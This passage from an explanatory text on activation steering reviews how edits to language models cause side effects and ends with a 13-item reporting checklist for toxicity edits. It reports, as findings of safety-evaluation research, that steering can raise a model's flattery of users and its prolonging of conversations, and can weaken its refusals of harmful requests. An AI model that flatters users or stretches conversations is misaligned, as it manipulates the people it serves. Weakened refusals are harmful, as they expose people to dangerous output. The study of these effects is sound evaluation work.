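About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers. It therefore makes sense to check answer length and the number of explained steps first, especially for a maths tutor. To predict other side effects, the researchers used unedited text to estimate how a displacement would travel through the later layers. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The method can help decide what to test, but it is too inaccurate to replace testing.

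The scores depend on a judge model. When one of the researchers rated answers on 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the study's standard on only four. None of the steering was designed to remove toxicity. The result is good evidence that side effects are common, but weaker evidence about which ones a toxicity edit would cause.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, examined edits closer to safety. They applied five steering methods to three models to make them more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to invent facts, or less biased, and then tested the models on 17 datasets covering seven areas. They define *entanglement* as the typical change on the datasets outside the target area:

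$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{edited}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ and $n$ is the number of such datasets.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure, whichever behaviour the edit targeted. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgment. A developer who tested only reasoning would have concluded that the edits had almost no side effects. Some changes were hard to anticipate. For example, edits meant to reduce invented facts moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

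The best method also depended on the model. For edits against bias, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement by the entanglement. Projecting out a difference of averages gave ratios of 5.2 to 6.8 on all three models. Adding such a difference at a single layer gave 4.1 on Llama but slightly negative ratios on the other two, where it made bias worse. Entanglement is a root-mean-square average, so it needs the same caution as an average over corpora. If one of 16 datasets falls by 20 points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 5.

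Goyal and Daumé divide these checks into three kinds. An edit has *general specificity* if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, *control specificity* if it preserves behaviours closely related to its target, and *robust specificity* if it still preserves those related behaviours under unfamiliar or adversarial prompts. Of the 12 earlier works on steering they reviewed, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity. For a toxicity edit, the related behaviours include recognising abuse, explaining why a slur offends, and discussing slavery or anatomy frankly. They also include refusing harmful requests, because steering a model for a benign purpose can weaken its refusals even when its general abilities remain intact.

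### A reporting checklist

Amogh Singh proposes a five-line standard for compressed models: declare a margin, run the paired test, report individual changes as well as the net change, state the required sample size, and release the results for each item. The following list extends that standard.

1. **Edit.** Model version, source and number of training texts, directions, layers, token positions, strength and any gate. State how much the results change when the edit is rebuilt from a different sample.
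2. **Intended use.** Estimated rate of toxic output, the number of replies that people read to obtain it, and the kinds of toxicity they found.
3. **Limits.** The required reduction in toxicity, a non-inferiority margin for each corpus and for the average, and the date on which the developer fixed them.
4. **Toxicity.** Prompts, number and length of continuations, classifier and version, the statistic used, and its uncertainty.
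5. **Competitors.** Results at several strengths for the edit, a safety prompt, fine-tuning, an output filter and random directions, with a comparison at equal toxicity.
6. **Separate data.** Which texts served to build the edit, which to choose its strength, and which for the final test.
7. **Loss.** The shift in nats per token for each corpus, the standard error by document, the 95th percentile, and the perplexity before and after. Report toxic text separately.
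8. **GSM8K.** Number of problems, how many the model lost and gained, the change in accuracy, the one-sided 95% bound, and the verdict: pass, fail or undecided. Include the decoding method, the answer-extraction rule and the result of a run at zero strength.
9. **Groups.** Loss shifts for dialects, for text about minority groups, and for documents with a large component along the toxic direction.
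10. **Behaviour.** Recognition of toxic text, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, answer length, flattery, and moral and political answers.
11. **Running costs.** Extra time, memory, retries and blocked answers.
12. **Decision.** Who gains, who bears the loss, and why the developer considers the exchange acceptable.
13. **Raw results.** The loss for each document and the outcome for each problem, for both models.
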